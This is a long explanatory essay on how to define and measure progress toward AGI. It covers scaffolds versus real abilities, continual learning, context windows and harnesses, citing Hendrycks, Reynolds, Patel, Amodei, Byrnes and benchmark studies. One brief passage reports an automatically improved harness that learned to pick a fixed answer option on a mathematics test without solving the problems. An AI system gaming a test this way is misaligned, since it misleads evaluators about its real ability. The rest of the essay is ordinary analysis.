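*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) sets out the first view. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive skills. Its measure draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10% to a total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

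| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

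GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and retain it. The sample tasks are ordinary, such as recalling a grocery list, summarising the end of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to the standard agreed earlier in the week.

These results are from 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the 57% is not an estimate for the models of late 2026. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no newer scores, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original table.

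A product built on a model with no long-term memory can still seem to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a capability contortion, in which a system uses its strengths to compensate for a serious weakness. Their main example is the use of a long context window, a form of working memory, in place of long-term storage, as when a coding agent reads a codebase before each task. They consider this inefficient and expensive, and say it fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. Their other example is search, which lets a model look up facts it would otherwise recall imprecisely or invent. They think this hides the model's inability to reliably retrieve what training stored in its weights, as well as its lack of an updatable memory of its own experience.

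Hendrycks and colleagues warn that anyone who mistakes contortions for real cognitive breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster watches an agent handle a large codebase, concludes that memory is solved and expects AGI soon. If they are right, that forecast is too early, because developers still have to build the missing part, perhaps a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power.

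That comparison fits badly with their own total, because adding up ten domains lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90%. They acknowledge the problem, say such a system would have a form of amnesia, and recommend reporting the ten scores separately.

All of this concerns when AGI, as the paper defines it, will arrive. The paper says that its score does not directly predict automation or how AI spreads through the economy. It also lists kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can run cyberattacks on power grids and "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. So someone could accept the account of contortions and still expect enormous effects long before any system scores 100%. The paper does address practical consequences, though,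 when it says that amnesia limits the usefulness of current systems.

Perrier and Bennett argued in *Position* (2025) that agents have this weakness even with external memory. An agent may appear to persist between sessions, but on their account this depends on how somebody selects, summarises and reinserts the record of earlier exchanges. If the record is incomplete or altered, the agent may drop or reverse an earlier decision.

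### Taking the support away

Reynolds (2025) responded to the ten-domain test in the same month, in *From Checklists to Clusters*. Reynolds agrees that contortions inflate scores, but argues that not every scaffold is a contortion. Reynolds calls a scaffold compensation if it extends an ability the system already has, and a contortion if it replaces an ability the system lacks. People use notebooks and calculators all the time, and can still function without them, though less efficiently.

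One can tell the difference by testing the system with its full support, then with the support damaged, then with none. Reynolds illustrates this with invented scores for two hypothetical systems, which both get 80% on retrieval with full support. One keeps the facts in a very long context window. Its score falls to 45% when testers shorten the window, and to 20% a day later with no context. The other looks facts up in a database. It scores 70% when 30% of the entries are corrupted or missing, and 65% with the database switched off. Reynolds reports no results from real models.

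Reynolds also suggests cut-offs. Support counts as compensation if each step lowers performance by less than 20 percentage points. It counts as contortion if the first step lowers performance by more than 30 points, or if removing the support completely causes near-total collapse. The context-window system loses 35 points at the first step, so its support counts as contortion. A system that lost 25 would fall between the two categories.

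Another part of the test measures lasting learning. Testers teach the system something, check that it has learned it, and test it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days, without tools or carried-over text. Retention is the average, over all items and delays, of

min(1, later score / first score).

If a system scores 90% on an item just after the lesson and 18% in each later session, its retention for that item is 0.2. A system that relies entirely on notes will score close to zero, however good the notes are, because it can't use them during the test.

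Reynolds also requires the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses to stay similar with and without the support. The measure is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of ten domain scores, and a good scaffold should keep it above 0.7. This check can easily miss a contortion confined to one domain. If retrieval alone falls from 50% to 20% in Reynolds's sample profile, the measure is still about 0.96, because the other nine scores haven't changed. The size of the drop in the affected domain is much better evidence.

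Reynolds wants evaluators to score systems with their supports degraded or removed, so that a system that scores 90% with a contorted scaffold and 45% without it gets credit for 45%. The reason is partly practical, because systems that depend on contortions abruptly stop working for their users. Reynolds predicts that, of two systems with equal test scores, the more stable one will do better in real use within six months. This prediction is worth testing, but the paper has no data on it.

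### A notebook that is always at hand

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) offers an argument against drawing the line at the model. It imagines two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role in his life as memory does in hers. They argue more generally that if we would readily call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

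Clark and Chalmers have a direct answer to removal tests. Otto would do worse without his notebook, but Inga would also do worse if a surgeon removed part of her brain. A drop in performance shows that the missing part mattered, but not whether it belonged to the system. Otto might also lose the notebook, but that doesn't disqualify it, since Inga loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk. Clark and Chalmers think what matters is that the information is there when the person needs it.

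Clark and Chalmers count only some tools as part of a mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can get at the information easily, trusts it automatically, and consciously accepted each entry in the past, though they were unsure whether the last condition was necessary. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would not qualify, and they thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions for most people. By these standards, a notes file that a scaffold loads at the start of every session is a reasonable candidate for being part of an agent, and an occasional web search is a weaker one.

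Critics object that comparing Otto's notebook to Inga's memory assumes its conclusion. Someone who thinks memory must be in the head will deny that the two do the same thing, and the story doesn't force them to change their mind. The example is also limited in a more practical way, because Otto's belief is about an address, which is easy to write down. A notebook couldn't give him a practised pianist's touch. One can therefore accept that Otto has the belief and still doubt that an agent's notes amount to continual learning, which covers skills as well as facts.

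Many of the sample tasks for long-term memory storage resemble the address more than the piano. A system with a searchable record of past conversations could produce last week's grocery list, so its score depends on whether testers count the record as part of the system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would count the record if it came built in. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, also has ten categories, but defines them by what a system accomplishes rather than how. They argue that outsiders will find it increasingly hard to isolate the model inside a product, and that the model's score alone would be a poor guide to how the product performs. They acknowledge the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

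The boundary between model and support also moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar games, describes how chain-of-thought reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers added to GPT-3 to make it write out intermediate steps. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. Anyone running a removal test on GPT-3 could have switched the technique off and called it a scaffold, but o1 had no separate scaffold to switch off.

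### Patchwork AGI

Both views become harder to apply when the support consists of other AI systems. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork, a network of specialised agents that can together do what none of them can do alone. In their hypothetical example, a group of agents produces a financial report. One agent takes the assignment and coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary. They say their framework concerns a future network, not today's agents.

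None of these agents would individually qualify as AGI on the ten-domain test. Removing the agent that reads filings would ruin the report, so by Reynolds's standard, relying on that agent looks like a contortion. But a bank that lost all its accountants would also stop producing accounts, and nobody concludes from this that banks can't do accounting. Reynolds evaluates a single agent and treats everything outside it as support, so the test assesses each agent correctly but doesn't assess the network. An evaluator could instead treat the network as the unit and remove its members one at a time. The test would then measure redundancy, meaning whether another agent can step in, which is useful to know but isn't what Reynolds designed the test to measure.

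The extended mind argument does only a little better. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's beliefs may lie partly in a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, given enough trust, reliance and access. A team of agents that always work together might meet that standard, but a team that a router assembles for one report and then dissolves is more like a guidebook consulted once. The client gets the same report from either team, so whether the team meets the standard doesn't affect the result.

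Tomašev and colleagues expect that humans may fill some of the gaps in a patchwork AGI. They concede that this threatens to make the idea trivial, because almost any system can do anything with enough human help. They still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents are in charge, meaning that the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work and give people only narrow or physical tasks.

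Whether such a network would matter depends on the connections between its agents. Agents need shared protocols to find one another and pass work along, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse if setting up these connections remains costly. Errors can also build up. If four agents work on a report, each does its part correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the report, about 81% of reports will be right. With ten agents the figure is 60%, unless they catch each other's mistakes. The network would also have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems beyond any single member, across many domains. Forecasters may miss the arrival of such a network, and some forecast questions exclude it by requiring a single, unified system.

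### What users keep and testers remove

The removal test is a good way to find out whether a model has an ability. It says much less about impact, because people who use the model will normally keep the support switched on. Impact depends on whether the support will be present, what it costs and how robust it is. If a system scores *s* with its support and *u* without it, and the support works a fraction *p* of the time, its average result is

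*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *u*.

With Reynolds's invented figures, if the support works 99% of the time, the two systems average 79.4% and 79.9%, a difference almost no customer would notice. If it works only 70% of the time, they average 62% and 75.5%, and the distinction between contortion and compensation becomes important. The distinction is also important wherever a single collapse would be disastrous, even if collapses are rare.

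An assistant can recall past conversations even if the model it uses can't do so alone. LongMemEval is a benchmark of questions about earlier chats between a user and an assistant. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) tested a small Llama 3 model with no memory store, and it got 1% right. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% with an external store. Eight different models scored between 92.2% and 95.6% with that store, so the store accounts for most of the performance. The two studies used different models, so comparing them is an imperfect test of what happens when the store is removed, but no model can recall what a user told it last month without some access to the conversation. Memory support doesn't help with every task. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a different memory scaffold helped none of ten models on long tasks and made six of them worse.

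Players of the games in *ARC-AGI-3* get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. On one game, BP35, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% both alone and with a harness that engineers had built for such games, so it lacked the ability with or without support. On a variant of another game, TR87, the same harness raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. The benchmark's official leaderboard excludes harnesses because it is meant to track general intelligence, although *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that better harnesses are economically valuable.

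This kind of agreement may not last. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that by October 2026 newer models were scoring 100% across the public games in harnesses that people had helped to develop, so BP35 is presumably no longer an obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the same set in a simple harness. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reached up to 97.4% with a minimal harness that stores the whole history and lets the model search it with code. The public games are easier than the private ones, and designers can study them in advance.

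Much of the cost of such support is the work of designing it. Lehmann and Vahdati point out that if an engineer has to study the failures and redesign the harness for each new task, the engineer's understanding improves rather than the system's ability to adapt. They tested whether models could do this work themselves. In 27 independent runs, a model built its own harness, saw the results on five games and revised the harness twice without human help. On 20 other games, the two revisions raised the score by an average of 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average gain may be zero. An organisation that wants good support for an unfamiliar kind of task may therefore still have to pay people to build it.

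Harnesses that improve on familiar tasks can also be fragile. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separated the gains from automatically improved harnesses into overfitting, extra computing and real improvement. In many settings, the gains came mostly from overfitting and extra computing. On a multiple-choice test of research mathematics, one harness acquired an instruction to pick a particular option without solving the problem. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, more of the gain carried over to new tasks.

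## Notes and long contexts in place of learning on the job

Learning on the job is probably the missing ability that AI forecasters argue about most. People are usually much better at a job after six months than on their first day. A language model doesn't improve this way, so its users have to supply past experience as text. If text is a good enough substitute for learning, AI could take over jobs that people learn through practice, even before anyone solves continual learning.

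### Four ways to carry experience forward

Changing the weights comes closest to what people do. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on records of past work, and it can gain skills as well as facts. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, which *TSRL* (2026) describes as a model getting worse at tasks it had already mastered when it learns new ones. A day of work in one office also produces very little training data. And providers keep prices down partly by running many customers' requests together through one shared model, which is harder if each customer's copy has its own weights.

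In-context learning lets a model adapt its output to examples, corrections or documents in its context window without changing its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from 2026, notes that a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and that a handful of examples can teach a model a new notation or writing style. The model loses everything it learns this way when the session ends.

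With retrieval, records stay in a store outside the model. Software searches the store and copies passages that look relevant into the context window. The store lasts, and it can be far larger than any window. But anything the search misses never reaches the model, and some lessons aren't stated in any passage. For example, an editor's habit of cutting long digressions may be visible only across a hundred edits, none of which mentions it.

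Memory files hold lessons that the agent or its user has written down. Coding agents, for example, load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. A related technique, compaction, has the model summarise a long session when the context window fills up, which can shrink hours of work to a few thousand tokens. Anything left out of the file or summary is lost. Patel found that after compaction Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

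Some experimental designs fall between these methods. Titans, which Google researchers described at the end of 2024, includes a small memory network whose weights change while the model reads, and change more when the input is surprising. Its successor, Hope, has several such parts that change at different speeds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* recounts a test in which a model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of its Manchu once Kalamang was introduced. A version with three levels of memory almost recovered its original performance. These were small models, though. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the versions of Hope had between one and eight billion.

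### Patel, Lambert and Amodei

Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that AI will not have large economic effects until models are capable of continual learning. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. These short, text-in, text-out tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He could have accepted that from a new employee, who would improve with feedback. If he rewrote the model's first few paragraphs, its later suggestions in that session became good, but it lost that improvement when the session ended.

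Patel compared writing prompts to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. No student learns to play, however good the instructions become. The comparison works well for skills that words can't convey. It works less well for a model asked to edit a transcript, because the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of edited prose. That model is more like an experienced musician who has just joined a new band and needs to know how this band plays.

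From this Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even then companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years, because data on each task is fairly easy to collect. Patel saw a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he expected AI companies to release early versions of continual learning within a year, and human-level versions five to ten years after that.

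In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel also points out that the companies were paying for practice environments in which models learn to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such tools on the job. In their February 2026 interview, Amodei answered that the practice is meant to produce general ability, much as training on the whole internet did, so it doesn't need to include every tool a model will meet.

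Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this diagnosis in a reply to Patel's essay. He guessed that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He saw the gap between AI and human learning as one of degree. Models needed more examples than people and were worse at judging their own work, but they were improving in both respects. He also thought that most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. In software, agents in mid-2025 fell short of people who had only three hours to work, mostly because the agents got confused or planned badly. Coding agents have since become much better without continual learning, as Greenblatt's view would predict.

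Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called continual learning as Patel described it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that AI systems don't need to learn as people do, any more than airliners need to fly like birds. He said users had not seen what a model could do with the full record of their work, because almost nobody had provided one in a form it could use. Lambert expected better tools for managing these records in 2026 and, perhaps in 2027, in-context learning that would feel like rapid adaptation. He accepted that the result might fall short of what AI companies call superintelligence.

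In February, Patel asked Amodei when AI would match a video editor who had been with him for six months. Amodei said that a model that was good at using a computer could prepare by watching the old interviews, studying the history of edits, reading what audiences said online and putting questions to Patel and his staff. He guessed that this was one to three years away, and thought that models still lacked reliable computer use. Patel disagreed, because his own tasks needed only text and he still hired people for them.

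Amodei then argued more generally that training gives a model far broader knowledge than any employee has, and that the context window supplies what is particular to the job. He thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he was confident that they were enough to generate "trillions of dollars of revenue". He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

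Amodei's revenue claim and Patel's employment claim can both be true. Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. AI companies could take in $2 trillion, about 4% of that total, without replacing anything like a quarter of white-collar workers. Amodei's confidence about revenue doesn't extend to Patel's larger question of whether AI will change most kinds of work.

Patel's best rejoinder was that few other jobs have an external memory like a codebase. Amodei replied that Patel was conceding the principle. If reading the codebase gives a model everything a person would have learned on the job, the context window has replaced learning in at least one large profession. So they largely agree about software, but disagree about how much of the knowledge in other jobs exists in readable form or could be recorded at a reasonable cost.

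### How much experience fits in a context window

Written experience takes up fairly little room. Suppose the text that matters in a job comes to 30,000 tokens a day, or about 22,000 words. Then 500 working days, roughly two years, come to

30,000 × 500 = 15,000,000 tokens.

A context window of a million tokens holds 33 of those days. A window 15 times larger would hold about 500, which is well beyond the time an employee needs to learn the job.

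Epoch AI, a research group, gets larger numbers by assuming a fuller record. One of its estimates adds a person's thoughts to the 30,000 tokens they read each day. Thinking in words for six hours, at a speaking pace of 125 words a minute, produces 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch AI rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day. Its other estimate is based on screenshots of the work, taken twice a second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens a second. The table extends both estimates to 500 eight-hour working days.

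| What the record contains | Tokens per day | Tokens for 500 days | What a million tokens holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that matters to the job | 30,000 | 15 million | 33 days |
| Text read, plus thoughts in words | 100,000 | 50 million | 10 days |
| Screenshots, two a second | 14.4 million | 7.2 billion | 33 minutes |

A single day of screenshots uses nearly as many tokens as 500 days of text. Which figure applies depends on what a learner has to keep. Nobody remembers every frame of their screen, so the screenshot figure is surely too high for most office work. A text record might be too thin for a video editor, who has to see the cut to judge it. By this measure, the material for some jobs already fits in a context window. Lambert cites an estimate that everything he has published in his newsletter comes to about 500,000 tokens. That would fit into context windows that existed in 2025,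 although he had never tried it.

Memory hardware sets a second limit. A model stores intermediate results for every token in the window in a key-value cache, so that it needn't recompute them. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, fifteen million tokens need 1.5 terabytes for a single user, about a tenth of the fast memory in a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The 7.2 billion tokens of screenshots would need about 50 racks. Epoch AI reports that Google held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it cost too much to run.

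Epoch AI also found that context windows had been growing about 30-fold a year. At that rate, a window of a million tokens would grow to 15 million in ten months. Patel, by contrast, told Amodei that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo but had stayed in roughly the same range for the two years since. Amodei called longer windows an engineering problem with no scientific obstacle, but he was still using a million tokens as his example in February 2026.

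A model may also be unable to use all of its advertised context window. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small vending-machine business, models sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their windows were full. Epoch AI says that in long conversations models can keep returning to earlier mistakes until users give up and start a new chat. Amodei suggested that performance declines partly because models are trained on short contexts and then sold with long ones. If that is right, more training on long contexts should help.

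### A student without linear algebra

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks most of this discussion relies on too weak an idea of learning. In 2026 he distinguished information, such as what happened last week, from knowledge, which includes new concepts and ways of thinking. His standard example of learning is a program like AlphaZero, which starts by playing at random and reaches expert level through a long series of changes to its weights. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5.

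Byrnes imagines training a language model on data from which someone has removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors, along with everything that depends on it, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He asks whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly and develop the subject further, and strongly predicts that it could not. Almost every sentence in such a book relates one unfamiliar concept to another, so a reader who understands none of them has nowhere to start. A human student spends weeks on the early chapters until they make sense, and her brain changes as she does so, while the model's weights stay fixed.

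The argument depends on how a transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the values computed for a token can draw on what the layer below computed for that token and earlier ones, so information can move up the stack and forward through the text, but never back down. A forward pass is one trip up the stack and ends with the choice of the next token. In a model with *L* layers (GPT-3 had 96), one pass can contain a chain of only about *L* dependent steps. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first work out what a matrix is and how matrices multiply, and each of these uses some of the layers.

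One reply is that models write as they think. Each token chosen after the last layer is fed back into the first, so a model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens can carry out a chain of up to *T* × *L* steps. With 96 layers and 10,000 tokens, that is 960,000 steps. The model could write itself a simple explanation of matrices, and as it read this back, its early layers could form a representation of the idea. The key-value cache would keep that representation available for processing later tokens. On this view, the cached activations (the values that the model computes as it reads) serve as a substitute for updated weights.

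Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's own notes only make the textbook longer. Each new forward pass has to process all of it with the same weights. The cache helps less than it may seem, because the early layers of a new token can use only what early layers computed for previous tokens. An insight that first forms in the late layers can get back to the early layers only as written text, and each token, chosen from 100,000 possibilities, carries at most about 17 bits of information.

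His critics accept that current models are probably bad at this kind of learning. They think reinforcement learning on long tasks could teach a model to write notes that suit its own early layers, and to notice when an explanation hasn't worked and try another. They also doubt that much work requires this kind of learning. They argue that even AI research draws mainly on mathematics and engineering that models already know from training.

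Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The limit on one forward pass is real, but neither side has measured whether thousands of passes can get round it in practice. Byrnes cites the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data as a sign that models depend on concepts learned in training. That is weak evidence, since the data would be worth buying even if models learned well in context. He also says models are most likely to fail in unusual private codebases, where many parts interact in ways that appear nowhere on the internet. This observation is more relevant to ordinary jobs than the spending on data.

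If Byrnes is right, notes and long contexts can't replace the kind of learning that creates a new science or that separates a student from an expert. But a lot of work doesn't require that kind of learning. A bookkeeper who changes employers has to learn new clients, new software and the boss's preferences, and can describe nearly all of it with concepts that any bookkeeper, or any current model, already has. Byrnes warns readers not to take his argument as proof that language models can't become extremely powerful.

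### Prompts against weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) examines whether developers should change a model's instructions or its weights to help it keep up with a changing world. It tested eight methods of both kinds on Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The model went through a series of stages, usually with about 500 training examples each, and the researchers kept testing it on both the current stage and the others.

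Two of the methods change only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, tests the variants and keeps the best, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons by adding and removing entries. Four methods change the weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains on correct answers, and a variant called SDFT also keeps the model close to its previous version. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write eight answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. SDPO trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones. The last two methods, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compress what the model reads into a small set of adjustable values.

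In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. With SDFT, the model learned more steadily, and SDFT was the only method that left it at or above the untrained model's scores on all three subjects. With the compression methods, the model barely learned the new tasks.

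Forgetting is a less serious problem for text than this experiment suggests. The experiment carried one evolving set of instructions from stage to stage. A company could save the finance instructions in a separate file and load them only for finance work, which would restore the lost ability. Skills learned by changing a model's weights are harder to keep separate, although a company can store old copies of the model.

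The second experiment used Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026, along with others that stayed the same. The researchers scored answers by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answers. GEPA was best at learning the changed facts, scoring 0.24 in the last period, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on them fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. However, many of the "changes" were only edits to formatting. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT and SDPO no longer lowered scores on the unchanged facts, and most methods learned almost nothing new. GRPO and SDPO did best, but their gains were small, at about 0.22 compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The apparent conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones probably came largely from the data.

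The third experiment tested predictions of whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. Training covered one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. GRPO did badly, apparently because it rewarded lucky guesses. GEPA and ACE also did badly on future years. SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on future years, but each year's test contained only 50 reports, so the score for a single year would typically be off by about seven percentage points by chance.

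The last experiment is the closest to office work. Agents carried out chains of steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised Qwen-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's work raised Qwen-8B's from zero to 40.0%. These results don't show which method is better, because the models differ and only the smaller one learned from a stronger agent. Both methods lost most of their benefit on longer chains, and the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of those with ten steps.

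The paper concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings. This seems right for an eight-billion-parameter model that can't reason step by step. But leading models are much better at using what they read, and the paper warns that its rankings may not hold for larger or reasoning models.

### Learning the rules of a strange game

Notes did better in a test with leading models. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 text games with hidden rules that no model could know from training. Some rules contradict common sense. In a game about office life, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Agents played the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each. Their weights never changed, so anything they learned had to pass from one attempt to the next as text.

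Learning is measured by the gain in average score from the first two or three attempts to the last two or three, with scores put on a common scale. The table shows this gain for two models.

| What passes to the next attempt | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete record of earlier attempts | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Written reflections on each attempt (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 |
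| Short general lessons (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 |
| Step-by-step routines from successes (AWM) | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| An evolving prompt and a helper program (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 |
| History kept in OpenCode, with files and a command line | +17.1 | +21.3 |

Neither model improved without a record, but both improved a lot with a good one, so text did carry learning from one attempt to the next. The content of the text matters, though. After one combination failed in a game about combining ingredients into gems, EvoTest added a rule to its prompt against trying many others, including one that would have worked. A complete record would have kept the original evidence, so the model could have checked the rule against it in a later attempt. Li, Qiu and colleagues conclude that keeping full records can be better than summarising them. That clearly holds for Kimi K3, but for Claude Opus 5 three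 of these methods produced almost the same gain.

OpenCode, a general coding scaffold, beat all the methods designed for learning. It lets the model decide when to look back at earlier results, run a calculation or check a plan. Anthropic's own scaffold raised the gain for Claude Opus 5 further, to 27.1 points.

Between 21 and 30 college students played each of the same games. The peak score of the best player in each game averaged 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode. But this compares the best of more than 20 people with a typical agent run. Averaged over all attempts, Claude scored 61.0 and those top players scored 53.5. People explored more widely than agents. After a bad attempt, they set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

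In ten of the games, the characters or layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same, as happens in a job when new customers arrive. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when nothing changed, but by 2.23 when the characters or layout did. Claude Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.10 points per attempt to 3.51. In one office game, Opus applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to a new one, while Sonnet tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning.

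These games don't settle Byrnes's objection, because lunches, bosses and gems are familiar ideas and only the rules connecting them are new. The games are also short enough that an agent can read its full record of ten attempts, whereas an employee has months of experience. The evidence from longer tasks, reported in *Beyond pass@1*, is worse.

### Where notes are enough

Notes and long contexts work best where the important knowledge is already written down, the ideas are familiar, and someone can check the results quickly. Software meets all three conditions unusually well, because the code is text and tests show whether a change works. Customer support with a good manual and searchable records of past cases probably comes close, as does routine legal or accounting work in a firm that keeps thorough files. In these jobs, notes and long contexts may already cover most of what a new employee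 learns in the first months, at least for tasks that fit within a session or two.

Patel's video editing is a harder case. An editor learns whether a choice was good from a remark by Patel or from how an audience responds weeks later. A model might infer much of this from the edit history, as Amodei expects. In February 2026 Patel rated models seven out of ten for finding clips, up from the five he had given his tools eight months earlier, but he still paid people to do it. The improvement came from better models, since the ones he used had no way to learn from him.

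An agent's space for notes only has to last until the next model release, not a whole career, because a new model can reread the old notes, condense them and perhaps understand them better than the model that wrote them. Suppose an agent reserves half of a million-token context window for its current task and adds 10,000 tokens of notes a day to the other half. That half fills up in 50 days. If the agent writes only 1,000 tokens a day and keeps the details in searchable files, the space lasts 500 days, and AI companies release new models more often than that. However, notes can still preserve a wrong conclusion, as EvoTest's did, and a new model may have no reason to doubt it.

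Text is the weakest substitute for learning when the work requires physical skill, judgement that experts can't explain, or research that needs concepts nobody has yet. These may only be learnable by changing the model's weights. Researchers disagree about how soon such updates will be practical. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with methods that he and Khurram Javed are developing at their company, Oak Lab. They argue that the world is too complex for any fixed model, so an agent has to keep updating itself.

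Until then, employers have to do much of the work that the substitute requires. A company that wants an AI system to learn its business from text has to record decisions and reasons that its staff now keep only in memory. Software companies had done much of this before coding agents existed, because programmers needed the records themselves. A company that starts now may need years to build comparable records, and its staff may not want to write down the knowledge that makes them hard to replace.

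## Search, checking and tools in place of reliable reasoning

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even a model that has all the information it needs may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In a job with many steps, one mistake can spoil everything after it, which is a good reason to expect AI to take over long jobs only once models reason much more reliably. Engineers have built fairly reliable systems out of unreliable models by running a model many times and checking the results, letting several copies vote, or giving the error-prone part of the work to a tool such as a calculator.

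### Many attempts and a verifier

Take a model that solves a certain hard problem on only 2% of its attempts, and suppose a verifier can recognise a correct solution. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.02 of success and the system makes *k* = 100 attempts, all 100 fail about 13% of the time, so the system succeeds about 87% of the time. Repeated attempts require more computing, and a user who continues until an attempt passes will need 50 on average.

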